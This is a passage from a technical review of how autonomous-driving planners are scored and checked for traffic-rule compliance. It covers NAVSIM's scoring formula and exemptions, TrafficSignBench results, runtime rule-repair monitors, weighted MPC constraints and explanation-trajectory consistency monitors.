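DDC is driving direction compliance, the direction score described earlier. TLC is traffic light compliance, which is 0 if any corner of the car enters an area closed by a red light. LK is lane keeping. HC and EC are history comfort and extended comfort, which replace the old comfort term.

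The formulas give these scores to a plan with one fault and full marks for everything else:

| Fault | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a red light | 1 | 0 |
| Drives 6 m or more against traffic in one second | 1 | 0 |
| Drives 2 to 6 m against traffic in one second | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fails lane keeping | 1 | 14/16 = 0.875 |
| Fails one comfort term | 10/12 = 0.83 | 14/16 = 0.875 |
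| Ignores a stop sign | 1 | 1 |
| Exceeds the speed limit | 1 | 1 |

The second version is clearly better on red lights and wrong-way driving. But a lane-keeping failure lowers the score as much as a comfort failure, and the benchmark still doesn't score compliance with stop signs or speed limits. *Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives lane keeping and Extended Comfort a weight of 2 because they are "generally more challenging, yet also less critical". That reasoning seems right for a car that wanders within its lane, but not for one that straddles a solid line.

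The lane-keeping term doesn't distinguish between crossing a dashed line and crossing a solid one, because it measures only the distance to a centreline. The supplement defines this distance from the closest lane, not from the route. In the 3.5 m lane shift described earlier, the car is more than 0.5 m from the closest centreline for only about 1.7 seconds. A failure requires two seconds, so the car passes either way.

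CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* describes milder penalties. Each infraction, whether a collision or a breach of a traffic regulation, multiplies the score by a fixed factor. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, so two vehicle collisions leave 36 percent of the score. CARLA also reports each type of infraction separately, and these figures are more informative about rule compliance than the total.

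### Junctions and the human-reference filter

NAVSIM doesn't score lane keeping or driving direction inside junctions. Cao and colleagues explain that vehicles often cross between lanes there while turning or merging, so the tests would penalize ordinary driving. As a result, a car can cut through the oncoming side of a junction without losing points on either measure. Zoox's recall concerned crossings at or near junctions, and several of the Tesla reports describe cars entering opposing lanes during a turn. The benchmark would miss any part of those errors that happened inside the junction.

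The second exemption uses the recorded human driver as a reference. For each term m,

filter(planner, human) = 1 if m(human) = 0, and otherwise m(planner)

If the human driver failed a term completely in a scene, every planner gets full marks for that term there. One reason for this filter is faulty labels. In an example from the supplement, a truck hides a right-turn signal and the dataset records it as red, although neighbouring video frames show that it was green. The human appears to run the light, and without the filter a planner that did the same would score zero. The other reason is that legitimate driving can fail a simple test, for example when a driver briefly enters the opposite lane to pass an obstacle or turns close to a parked car.

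The filter lets NAVSIM include traffic lights despite the bad labels that kept them out of the first version. But it also removes the planner's penalty when the human really did break the rule, regardless of how large the planner's violation is. If the human drives 7 m in the oncoming lane, a planner that drives 40 m in it isn't penalized.

The filter applies only when the human driver scores zero, so a planner can score higher by copying a worse violation. Suppose a human passes a double-parked van at 5 m/s and covers 5 m of the oncoming lane in one second. The human gets ½ for driving direction, and a planner that copies the manoeuvre also gets ½. If both pass the van at 7 m/s, the human gets 0 and the planner gets full marks. The Autoware Foundation includes the same filter in its driving software and counts a human score as zero only if it is within a billionth of zero, so the same thing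 would happen there.

### A planner that ignores the scene

On NAVSIM's main test set, the constant-velocity baseline, which drives straight ahead in every scene, scores 100 for comfort, 57.8 for staying in the drivable area and 20.6 overall. The human drivers score 99.9 for comfort.

The drivable-area figure partly reflects the filtering in *NAVSIM*, which leaves out every scene in which this baseline scored above 0.8. In the unfiltered recordings, according to Dauner and colleagues, the baseline stays in the drivable area 89.7 percent of the time and scores 78.7 overall, compared with 90.9 for the humans. Filtering therefore lowered its drivable-area score by about 32 points but left its comfort score at 100.

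The paper also tests 13 versions of TransFuser, a planner that combines cameras with a laser scanner. Twelve score 100 for comfort. The other scores 98.6 and is the only version that doesn't receive the car's own speed and acceleration. Cutting the laser scanner's range to 16 m leaves comfort at 100 but lowers the drivable-area compliance score to 88.3, from between 91.3 and 93.0 in the standard versions.

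### Whether comfort still separates planners

In November 2026, Chen and colleagues compared 19 planners on the first version of the score. Eighteen scored between 99.3 and 100 on comfort and the other scored 96.7, while total scores ranged from 81.7 to 93.6. Comfort adds nearly the same amount to every total, so it has almost no effect on the ranking.

Their comparison of 12 planners on the second version shows which terms still separate them. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the most that each range could change a planner's total:

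| Term | Lowest to highest score | Largest effect on the total, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | 88.2 to 99.1 | 10.9 |
| Extended Comfort (11 planners) | 53.9 to 87.9 | 4.3 |
| Driving direction | 97.8 to 99.8 | 2.0 |
| Lane keeping | 90.9 to 97.7 | 0.9 |
| Traffic lights | 99.3 to 99.9 | 0.6 |
| History Comfort | 97.3 to 98.3 | 0.1 |

Extended Comfort can therefore affect the ranking about seven times as much as red lights, even though running a red light is a far more serious fault in any single scene. The high traffic-light scores can also overstate how reliably planners stop at red lights, because a scene without a red light counts as a pass. If one scene in twenty had a red light within reach, a planner that ran one in ten of those lights would still score 99.5.

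Extended Comfort does separate planners, but its scores show little relation to how well they keep to their lanes. World4Drive has the lowest Extended Comfort score and the highest lane-keeping score. Across the 11 planners with both scores, the rank correlation is 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Eleven planners are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

The second version's harder test, navhard, gives stronger evidence. It first scores a plan in a real recorded scene. It then scores new plans that the planner makes from artificial camera images, which show the scene four seconds later from positions up to 2 m to either side of where the human driver was. Plans from positions close to the end of the first plan count most, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

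Chen and colleagues report scores from both stages for four planners. Lane-keeping scores fall by 35 to 50 points from the first stage to the second, where they range from 45.4 to 60.8. History Comfort falls by at most 2.4 points and stays above 93. Many of these plans must therefore have failed lane keeping while passing the comfort test.

The off-centre starts make lane keeping harder but still possible. A car that starts 2 m from the centreline, pointing along the lane, can return to within 0.5 m of the centreline in two seconds with a peak lateral acceleration of about 1.2 m/s². The artificial images may also confuse planners in ways that real images would not.

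Cao and colleagues checked their two-stage score against full closed-loop simulation with 83 planners. The two-stage score explained 80 percent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 percent for a single-stage score. They had to leave out the traffic-light, lane-keeping and Extended Comfort terms because nuPlan can't score these in closed loop, so the result doesn't show that the red-light and lane-keeping scores predict what a planner does when it drives continuously.

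Comfort scores can vary much more in closed-loop tests. *DriveWLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five planners in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with realistic camera images. VAD has the highest comfort score (95.3) but the worst scores for avoiding collisions (41.2) and staying on the road (90.3). UniAD's collision-avoidance score of 65.6 is almost the best, although its comfort score is the lowest (66.3). VAD completes only 30 percent of its routes on average, so its comfort score may be high because it crashed before reaching the parts that call for hard braking.

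### Planners trained on the score

Many planners now learn from the benchmark's scoring program. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the sub-scores of each candidate trajectory, combines the predictions using the official formula and chooses the highest-scoring candidate. Wang and colleagues use the sub-scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. *DriveVLA-M0* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the scoring program to find scenes where its planner does badly, stores them, and briefly retrains part of the planner when the planner meets a similar scene.

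CLOVER scores 94.5 on the first version of the benchmark, almost the same as the human drivers' 94.8. But the scoring formula doesn't measure whether a driver stops at stop signs, so the similar scores don't show that CLOVER does this as reliably as people do.

Training on a rule checker is a reasonable way to teach a rule, and it may well make these planners safer on the rules the formula includes. But the planner can also learn the checker's mistakes and exemptions. Zhu and colleagues found that several planners drove against traffic slightly more after being optimised for a benchmark score. Testing a planner with a checker it was not trained on would better show whether it had learned the rule itself.

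### TrafficSignBench

In September 2026, Smirnova and colleagues published TrafficSignBench, which tests one rule at a time. They argue that NAVSIM "does not capture even basic rule compliance". This criticism is fair for the first version, which they cite, but the second version checks for red-light violations and wrong-way driving. Neither version tests most of the rules in TrafficSignBench.

The researchers added 34 traffic signs to the MetaDrive simulator and wrote a rule checker for each. They followed the Russian traffic code, but 84 to 100 percent of the signs have an equivalent in each of the six other countries they examined. Some signs only end a restriction or have the same effect as another, so the 34 signs give 29 scenario types. Each type has 20 test maps taken from real Moscow streets, and each map has ten variations of traffic and starting conditions, for a total of 5,800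 test scenes.

The scenes are designed so that a car is unlikely to obey a sign by accident. In routing scenes, the prohibited street is the shorter way to the destination. In scenes about giving way, a line of cars arrives on the main road just as the tested car reaches it.

The main measure is the share of runs in which the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Compliance alone would be ambiguous, because a car that crashes before the turn also makes no illegal turn.

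The study covers 17 planners. Eight are standard: the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), four variants of it, two planners trained by reinforcement learning (PPO and CaRL), and PlanT-2, which learned by imitation. Another eight are the same planners with the rules enforced from outside, for example by braking hard before a stop line. The last is a version of PlanT-2 that the researchers fine-tuned, meaning that they trained it further, on successful drives by the rule-enforced planners. It also receives the signs as input. Some of the results, in percent:

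| Planner | Reached destination | Collided | Obeyed sign and arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 66.4 | 21.0 | 7.2 |
| Best IDM variant | 51.8 | 19.2 | 9.0 |
| PPO | 67.9 | 27.5 | 3.2 |
| CaRL | 73.7 | 21.0 | 2.9 |
| PlanT-2 | 56.1 | 43.3 | 5.9 |
| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | 74.8 | 12.0 | 72.3 |
| CaRL, rules enforced | 81.3 | 13.0 | 80.0 |

CaRL reached its destination more often than any other standard planner, but in about 71 percent of its runs it arrived after breaking the rule under test.

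When the researchers hid the signs' identity in the 580-scene test described earlier, the fine-tuned planner's joint score fell from 72.8 to 15.4 percent. The table gives the joint scores by type of rule, in percent:

| Type of rule | Scenario types | Best standard planner | Fine-tuned PlanT-2 | 580 scenes, sign named → unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 6 | 18.6 | 57.2 | 55.5 → 12.6 |
| Speed | 4 | 34.6 | 96.2 | 96.3 → 17.5 |
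| Obstacles and reserved lanes | 8 | 3.7 | 90.8 | 83.8 → 5.6 |
| Routing | 11 | 1.1 | 58.4 | 65.6 → 23.4 |

The drop shows that the planner relies on sign identity, but it does not show how well a planner trained without signs could do. Unnamed signs never appeared in training, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. The planner obeyed the sign in 90.3 percent of cases in this sample, compared with 96.6 percent in the full test. That gap is probably not due to chance, but it is small compared with the effect of removing the signs.

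### Reading the low scores

The standard planners had no explicit access to the rules, and in routing scenes the destination leads them straight past the sign. Routing scenes make up 11 of the 29 types, so a planner that failed them all could score at most 62 percent. The scores of 2.9 to 9.0 percent therefore show how planners perform without explicit access to the rules, not that their planning methods are incapable of following them. Fine-tuning supports this reading, because the additions for handling signs made PlanT-2 only 0.4 percent larger.

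The joint score also measures arrival. This greatly affects the score of the fine-tuned planner, which obeyed the sign but failed to arrive in 24.7 percent of runs and broke the rule in only 3.4 percent. It has less effect on the scores of the standard planners, which arrived after breaking the rule in 42 to 71 percent of runs, calculated by subtracting the joint score from the arrival rate.

The usual driving measures did little to reveal these rule violations. Across the eight standard planners and the fine-tuned one, the rank correlation between driving score and joint score was −0.20. Without the fine-tuned planner, which did well on both, the correlation is about −0.7 (calculated from the published results), so the standard planners with better driving scores tended to obey fewer signs. One likely reason is that taking a prohibited shortcut helps a planner reach its destination.

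Collision rate tracked the joint score much more closely, with a correlation of −0.93, so planners that crashed less usually scored higher. But it doesn't show how often a planner breaks rules. The best IDM variant collided in 19.2 percent of runs and the fine-tuned planner in 12.0 percent, but their joint scores were much further apart, at 9.0 and 72.3. For routing rules, the correlation was only 0.07. Five of the nine planners are versions of IDM, so they provide less independent evidence than nine unrelated planners would.

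TrafficSignBench doesn't show how smoothly planners drove when they broke rules, because Smirnova and colleagues don't report a smoothness score for each planner. They do describe the rule-enforced IDM planners as "consistently smooth" and used comfort as a criterion when choosing drives for training. CaRL's ride was comfortable for its speed in Bench2Drive, but that benchmark uses a different simulator and different tasks. Since the planners drive in closed loop, the researchers could calculate acceleration and jerk for the same runs and compare them with the rule checkers' results.

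The benchmark also gives planners the signs as data, so planners don't have to read them from camera images, and each scene tests only one main rule. A complete driving system would probably do worse than the fine-tuned planner, because it would miss or misread some signs and would sometimes have to follow several rules at once.

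## Checking and enforcing rules while the vehicle drives

Benchmarks and scenario searches find weaknesses before a planner goes on the road, but they can't stop a particular violation there. A runtime monitor checks the planner's output while the vehicle is driving, evaluating the rule formulas on each new trajectory before the controller acts on it.

The monitor has to predict part of the scene, because the plan extends a few seconds into the future. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a red light 30 m away, and its plan continues through the junction. The plan breaks the rule only if the light is still red when the car reaches it in three seconds. The car needs 12.5 m to stop at 4 m/s², so it can drive on for 1.75 seconds before it has to brake. Intervening at once may cause needless braking, but after 1.75 seconds the car has to brake harder than 4 m/s² to stop in time.

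### Repairing the part of a plan that breaks a rule

Lin and colleagues built a program that looks for this last moment. It sits between the planner and the controller and works with any planner. When a plan breaks a rule, the program keeps the plan up to the last point from which the car can still comply, and replaces the rest. Their stop-sign example shows the steps:

1. **Split the rule into alternatives.** Before the car drives, the program rewrites the formula as a list of conditions, any one of which is enough. A plan obeys the stop-sign rule if the line stays ahead of the car throughout, if there is no stop sign, if a traffic light governs the junction, or if the car has already stood still at the line for three seconds. A fifth condition covers a line that the car had passed earlier.
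2. **Find the violation.** The plan covers four seconds, and the car crosses the line after 3.0 seconds without having stopped.
3. **Choose a condition to satisfy.** A satisfiability solver searches for true and false values that make a logical formula true. It starts with the condition that seems easiest to change, judged by its rule margin. Here that is the one about having passed the line earlier, but no manoeuvre can change the past. The program rules it out, and the solver moves on to "the line stays ahead".
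4. **Find the last point for complying.** The program simulates full braking and full acceleration from different points in the plan. (For rules about lanes, it also simulates full steering.) In this case, full braking still works 2.4 seconds into the plan.
5. **Compute reachable sets.** A reachable set contains every state, such as a position and speed, that the car can be in at a given moment while meeting the chosen condition. The program computes one for each time step from the last point onwards. It makes the sets slightly too large, so that they exclude no valid trajectory. If a set is empty, the program returns to step 3.
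6. **Optimise and check.** An optimiser finds a smooth trajectory through the sets. The program sends it to the controller only if it passes the original rule.

The repaired plan in this example stops before the line. Once the car has stood there for three seconds, it meets the stopping requirement, so the monitor accepts a plan that crosses the line.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 150 recorded scenes from German roads in which a driver had broken a rule. They used that driver's trajectory as the plan to repair. For comparison, they ran two planners that start again from scratch, one that solves a single large optimisation problem with the rules as constraints and one that samples many candidate trajectories. The table shows how often each method found a lawful trajectory, in percent:

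| Method | Safe distance and speed limit | Stop sign | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 98.5 | 98.9 | 75.0 |
| New plan by optimisation | 97.7 | 69.7 | 33.3 |
| New plan by sampling | 98.4 | 67.0 | 32.4 |

Repair took 114 ms on average and less than 200 ms in over 96 percent of scenes. In one example of each type of violation, repair took 88 to 193 ms, while the optimisation took 0.7 to 2.4 seconds.

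A quarter of the priority violations remained. In some recordings, no lawful trajectory existed from the starting point. In others, the program had split the rule too strictly, or the reachable sets were so loose that the repaired trajectory could fail the final check. When repair fails, the car needs a fallback, and Lin and colleagues suggest either a plan that breaks the rules as little as possible or a fail-safe trajectory that remains safe indefinitely.

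They also ran the program on a Volkswagen van whose planner didn't account for formal traffic rules. The planner kept planning trajectories across a stop line, but the van stopped in front of it. The van stood there for about 5 seconds instead of 3 because the sensor software slowed the computer down. The test shows that a check can change how a real car drives, but it covered only one rule at one stop line and doesn't show how much repair would lower the rate of violations in ordinary traffic.

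### Ranked constraints inside the planner

An engineer can also put the rules into the planner itself. Model predictive control is a form of optimising planner that computes the best trajectory for the next few seconds, carries out the first step, then recomputes. The controller that Hajieghrary and colleagues published with their rule catalogue in July 2026 computes a three-second trajectory ten times a second.

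A constraint can be hard or soft. The solver must satisfy a hard constraint, whereas it may break a soft one at a price. Hajieghrary and colleagues use hard constraints only for the car's speed, acceleration and steering. Everything else is soft, including collisions and the road edge, and belongs to one of four levels:

| Level | Constraints | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collisions, road edge | 100,000,000 |
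| 2 | Speed limit, traffic lights, staying near the route | 100,000 |
| 3 | Braking, jerk, lateral acceleration | 100 |
| 4 | Distance to other vehicles | 1 |

At each time step, the solver adds a penalty equal to the weight times the square of the violation. Exceeding the speed limit by 3.2 m/s therefore adds about the same penalty as going 10 cm beyond the permitted road edge. Breaking an important rule carries a large penalty, but a large enough gain on less important rules can still outweigh it. Hajieghrary and colleagues say so and don't claim that their controller strictly preserves the ranking.

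**How comfort buys a violation.** Take the earlier planner that weighs squared acceleration against a fixed penalty for running a red light, and replace that penalty with ρs² for stopping s metres past the line. From 13.9 m/s, with the line 20 m ahead, stopping with steady braking costs

v³ / (2(20 + s)) + ρs²

With ρ = 1, the optimal stopping point is 1.5 m past the line. With ρ = 100, it is 1.7 cm past. No finite weight stops the car exactly at the line, because the first few millimetres of violation add almost no penalty while each one makes the braking slightly gentler. With a penalty of ρs, without the square, any ρ above 3.4 would stop the car at the line. Hajieghrary and colleagues discuss this alternative but chose squares because their solver then worked more reliably.

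**Hard constraints can leave no path.** If the same car can brake at no more than 4 m/s², it needs 24 m to stop. A hard constraint at the line then rules out every trajectory, so the solver returns no plan, although the car still needs a command. The constraint may also be stricter than the law. The controller's traffic-light constraint limits speed to 0.5 m/s anywhere within 30 m of a red light. As a soft constraint, it slows the car increasingly as it gets closer, but as a hard one it would make the car stop or crawl 30 m before the line. The optimisation planner in the tests by Lin and colleagues had a similar problem because it replaced the area where two cars' paths cross with a larger, simpler shape, which left no permitted path in two thirds of the priority scenes.

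A less obvious weakness of the controller is that all constraints on one level share a single violation variable at each time step. This keeps the problem small, but the penalty depends only on the largest violation. For example, the route constraint allows the car to be up to 2 m from the recorded human's position. If the car is 4 m away, the shared variable is already 2, so the car can also exceed the speed limit by 2 m/s without increasing the penalty.

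The controller drove 150 recorded Waymo scenes in simulation, and its average compliance across 16 safety and regulatory rules was 93.6 percent. A replay of the human drivers scored 93.7 percent, and two simpler planners scored 91.8 and 91.5 percent. But the controller's compliance was 2.3 points lower than the humans' on the speed limit, and 2.1 and 2.9 points lower on two rules about staying on the road. These losses occurred almost entirely in scenes where the car was far from the human's path. Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute them to the car recovering its position in the hardest scenes.

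Ranking the rules helped. Average compliance was 0.04 points below the humans' with ranked rules and 0.91 points below with equal weights on all four levels. Raising all four weights to the highest value widened the gap slightly, to 1.03 points, so the order of the rules mattered more than the size of the penalties.

Twelve of the 25 rules have no term in the controller, including those on stop signs, crosswalks and yielding to priority. The controller still scored 98.8 percent for stop signs, because few scenes had one within range. It also receives the human's recorded drive as a weak reference, which would help if the human slowed down for a stop sign, but a car on a new street has no such recording.

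The median computation took 28 ms, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds, during which a car at 13.9 m/s travels 80 m. With a time limit of 90 ms, the slowest took 104 ms, and about 12 percent stopped before finishing. An unfinished solution can contain impossible motion, in the worst case a jump of 15.5 m in a single step. The controller therefore uses only the solution's steering and acceleration, and recalculates the car's next position with the bicycle model. Average compliance was about the same with and without the time limit. These times were measured on a workstation, and the computers in cars may be slower.

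### Rule costs during training

A third possibility is to teach the rules to a learned planner, so that nothing has to check or correct its output on the road. Ye and colleagues do this with a diffusion planner, which starts from random noise and turns it into a trajectory in several steps. They took a planner trained by imitation and trained a small part of it further, adding the cost of broken rules to the usual imitation error:

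total = imitation error + 0.004 · Σ wᵢJᵢ

Each Jᵢ is close to zero while the planned trajectory obeys rule i, and grows with the square of the violation. The weights w are 2.5 for collisions, 1.5 for progress, 0.8 each for lane boundaries, speed and comfort, and 0.5 for physical feasibility, so progress counts almost twice as much as lane keeping. Before the costs are rescaled, a plan that is half a metre over the lane boundary throughout has a cost of about 0.8, and a plan that falls 5 m short of its expected progress has a cost of 1.5. Training also divides each cost by its recent average, so the actual trade-off between the rules varies.

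There is no separate cost term for running a red light. When a light is red, the training moves the progress target to 2 m before the stop line, so the planner gains nothing by going further. But the progress cost penalises only plans that fall short of the target, so a plan that continues through the junction gets no extra penalty for the red light.

The results on nuPlan's hardest test set, with traffic that reacts to the car, are as follows (higher is better):

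| Planner | Total | Collisions | Drivable area | Speed limit | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9 | 87.0 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Trained further without rule costs | 69.2 | 88.4 | 96.0 | 98.4 | 90.4 |
| Trained further with rule costs | 70.6 | 92.1 | 95.6 | 98.3 | 90.1 |

The rule costs clearly reduced collisions. Further training without the rule costs did just as well on the drivable area and the speed limit, so those small gains probably didn't come from the rules. The total score also rose on a random test set, from 82.8 to 84.5, but fell on a third set, from 82.7 to 81.4, because the car made less progress. None of these scores includes red-light compliance.

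Training also doesn't guarantee that any single plan will follow the rules. Ye and colleagues added a network that estimates how strongly each rule affects the current trajectory, which could help an engineer diagnose a failure. The network adds no measurable delay to the 250 ms the planner takes to produce each plan. However, its estimates correlate only weakly with later lane violations (0.23), and they don't change the trajectory.

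### Rules that resist formulas

All the methods so far need someone to write the rule as a formula or a cost function. Cheng and colleagues train LSRE to recognise stopped school buses, approaching ambulances and roadworks without either. A large vision-language model can recognise these situations from camera images, but the one they tested took 2.9 seconds per decision, including the connection to a remote server.

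LSRE uses the large model only during training, to label every tenth frame of simulated drives as safe or as a violation. A smaller network compresses the images from four cameras into a short list of numbers and learns to predict how those numbers will change. A classifier learns to reproduce the labels from the numbers. Only the smaller network and the classifier run in the car, and a decision takes about 9 ms. LSRE can also apply the classifier to predicted frames up to five seconds ahead, to warn of a violation before it happens.

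In simulated school-bus scenes like those in its training, LSRE classified 93 percent of frames correctly, compared with 97 percent for the large model. In scenes that looked different and for which it had only ten training clips, LSRE scored 80 percent and the large model 82 percent. Across all the situations, LSRE detected 99.8 percent of events, on average 2.5 seconds before they began.

In 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, Cheng and colleagues found that LSRE wrongly flagged 8.3 percent of frames, which fell to 0.98 percent after they added a filter that ignores small fluctuations near the threshold. The drive contained none of the special situations, so it didn't test the harder task of distinguishing a bus that is loading children from one that is merely parked.

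For the school-bus scenes, the published accuracy and detection rates imply that LSRE flagged about 6 percent of the safe frames in familiar scenes and 29 percent in unfamiliar ones. Some of these flags were probably early warnings, which count as errors in a frame-by-frame score. Even so, a car that braked at every flag would often brake too early or for no reason.

LSRE only detects violations. Cheng and colleagues leave the car's response to future work, so the tests don't show whether detection would improve the car's driving.

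### Comparing a planner's reasons with its trajectory

Some planners now write a short explanation with each trajectory. If the explanation mentions a red light but the trajectory drives through it, a monitor could detect the contradiction without a formula for the rule. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this idea on 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia.

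People who checked the explanations against the video rejected a third of them, mostly for describing something that wasn't there, such as a car ahead when the car was in the next lane. Of the 100 that remained, 26 didn't match the trajectory.

The monitor gives the explanation and the trajectory to a language model, which rates how well they match on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. At first the language model received only positions and speeds, and it often mistook a bend in the road for a sideways manoeuvre. In one case the planner's explanation described a slight move to the left, but its trajectory ended 6.6 m to the right of where the car had been pointing. The road curved right, and the car had moved left relative to its lane, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. Yu and colleagues therefore added the distance from the lane centre, taken from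 a detailed map, to the language model's input.

With the best of four language models, Claude Opus 5.5, the map reduced the monitor's false alarms from 15 to 4 among the 74 matching pairs and raised the number of mismatches it caught from 18 to 21 out of 26. Yu and colleagues didn't time this version because the service they used doesn't report the time for each query, so it is unclear whether the most accurate version could keep up with a planner that produces ten plans a second.

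Checking whether a trajectory matches the planner's explanation also doesn't establish whether the trajectory is safe. Nine of the 100 trajectories were unsafe, and the monitor flagged seven of them, along with 18 of the 91 safe ones. The two unsafe trajectories it missed matched their explanations. If a planner mistakes a red light for a green one, says it will proceed because the light is green, and proceeds, its explanation and trajectory agree. Yu and colleagues removed unreliable explanations by hand before testing the monitor, but nobody can do that while the car is driving.

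As with LSRE, the monitor only raised alarms. It did not alter any trajectory.

### Checking candidate paths against stated facts

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, went a step further and let statements about the scene change the plan. A vision-language model writes a fact sheet with the state of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line, the free space on each side, which lanes are oncoming and where other road users are. A fixed program then compares each of the planner's 32 candidate paths with the facts. It removes any path that

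- leaves the stated free space by more than 0.5 m,
- comes within 0.5 m of a stated road user,
- enters an oncoming lane,
- passes the stop line at a red light, or
- goes more than 3 m beyond the first place where the car has to stop.

The planner takes the highest-ranked of the remaining paths. If none remain, it keeps its original choice, so the check can't prevent a violation that all 32 candidates share.

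Jain and colleagues left the planner, Drive-JEPA, unchanged so that any difference had to come from the check. On navhard, the harder NAVSIM test, the check raised the extended score by 2.4 points. Facts from a different scene lowered it by about a point, so the content of the facts seems to matter. But the check scored only 2.0 points higher than a control that altered the plan in the same scenes without using any facts, and that difference could be due to chance. With exact facts from the map and annotations, the advantage over the control was 3.6 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

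The quality of the facts is a likely bottleneck. The model missed about a third of the red lights in real images, and it described the way as clear in one in five real scenes where the car had to stop.

Jain and colleagues then improved the planner in other ways, which raised its navhard score from 41.2 to 51.8 without using the facts. Adding a simpler check, which only limits how far the car may travel, brought the score to 52.2, a difference within the noise. On the ordinary NAVSIM test, the same check lowered the score from 90.2 to 88.2. The check helped mainly in scenes where the original planner had failed, and did harm in the others. A false statement that the car must stop soon reduces the car's progress in a scene that the planner would have handled well.

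The check still has a practical advantage, because each change to a plan follows from one stated fact, and an engineer can look up whether that fact was true. When Jain and colleagues instead gave the facts to two neural networks as additional input, they detected no benefit.

### When the monitor repeats the planner's mistake

A monitor can't correct false information about the scene if it relies on the same information as the planner. If both classify a red light as green, the monitor accepts the plan, however good its formula is. An attack on shared data has the same effect. In the Ingolstadt study, the attacker could alter the value for the car's distance from the lane centre, and a lane monitor that used this value would have the same false input as the planner.

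Most of the tests above avoided this problem by supplying accurate information. Lin and colleagues took their 150 scenes from drone recordings, Hajieghrary and colleagues used the simulator's true positions, and Yu and colleagues took the lanes from the simulator's map. The results show how well the methods work when the scene is known, but not how many violations they would prevent when perception fails, as it may have in several of the recalls and investigations described earlier.

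A monitor with its own source of information can catch some of these errors, even if that source is poor. Suppose the planner's perception misses one red light in 100. A monitor that shares this perception misses the same ones. Adding a separate detector that misses a third of red lights, like the model used by Jain and colleagues, would reduce the rate of missed lights to one in 300, provided its misses are unrelated to the planner's. If half of the planner's misses happen because a lorry hides the signal from both, the rate would fall only to one in 150.

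Two networks that use the same camera are less independent than they seem, because low sun or a dirty lens affects both. A more independent check could use a different type of sensor, a map from a different supplier, or a signal transmitted by the traffic light itself. Each has its own faults (a map doesn't show roadworks that began this morning), but these are less likely to occur at the same time as the camera's.

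The system also needs a rule for when its sources disagree. In the Austin school-bus incident, the Waymo car decided to stop but then drove on because a wrong answer from the remote assistant, a separate source, overruled that decision. The car would have stayed where it was if it had been allowed to proceed only when both sources agreed that the way was clear. Such a rule would also cause more needless stops, because either source alone could stop the car.

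### False alarms and forced stops

Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because violations are rare. At LSRE's rate of 0.98 percent of frames, a car that meets a stopped school bus once in 100 hours, as supposed earlier, would have about an hour of false alarms for each bus.

The danger of a false alarm depends on how the autonomous car responds. Suppose another car follows 10 m behind at the same 13.9 m/s, and its driver takes one second to react and can brake at 7 m/s². If the autonomous car brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by at most 2.6 m. If the autonomous car brakes at 7 m/s², the following car would need a gap of 13.9 m to stop in time, so it hits the autonomous car.

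Waiting until the last possible moment to intervene, as the repair method does, gives the signal time to change and the planner time to correct itself, but it leaves only hard manoeuvres. In the stop-sign example, the car would have crossed the line 0.6 seconds after that moment. At 5 m/s, it would have had 3 m left to stop and needed to brake at 4.2 m/s², slightly over nuPlan's comfort limit. Lin and colleagues mention that the program could assume weaker braking when it looks for the last possible moment. The car would then brake earlier and more gently, but more interventions would turn out to be unnecessary.

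A comfort filter placed after the rule monitor could make things worse by rejecting a hard but lawful stop. Engineers who use both should let the rule monitor override the comfort filter.

Stopping in a freeway lane, in the middle of a junction or on a level crossing can be more dangerous than the violation it prevents. If a plan drifts over a lane line, it is usually better to stay in the lane and keep moving than to stop. A fallback stop is also a trajectory, so the monitor can apply the same rules to it and compare it with the alternatives.

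Benchmarks reveal little about this risk. NAVSIM's at-fault collision term, for example, wouldn't penalise a planner that stopped for no reason and was hit from behind.
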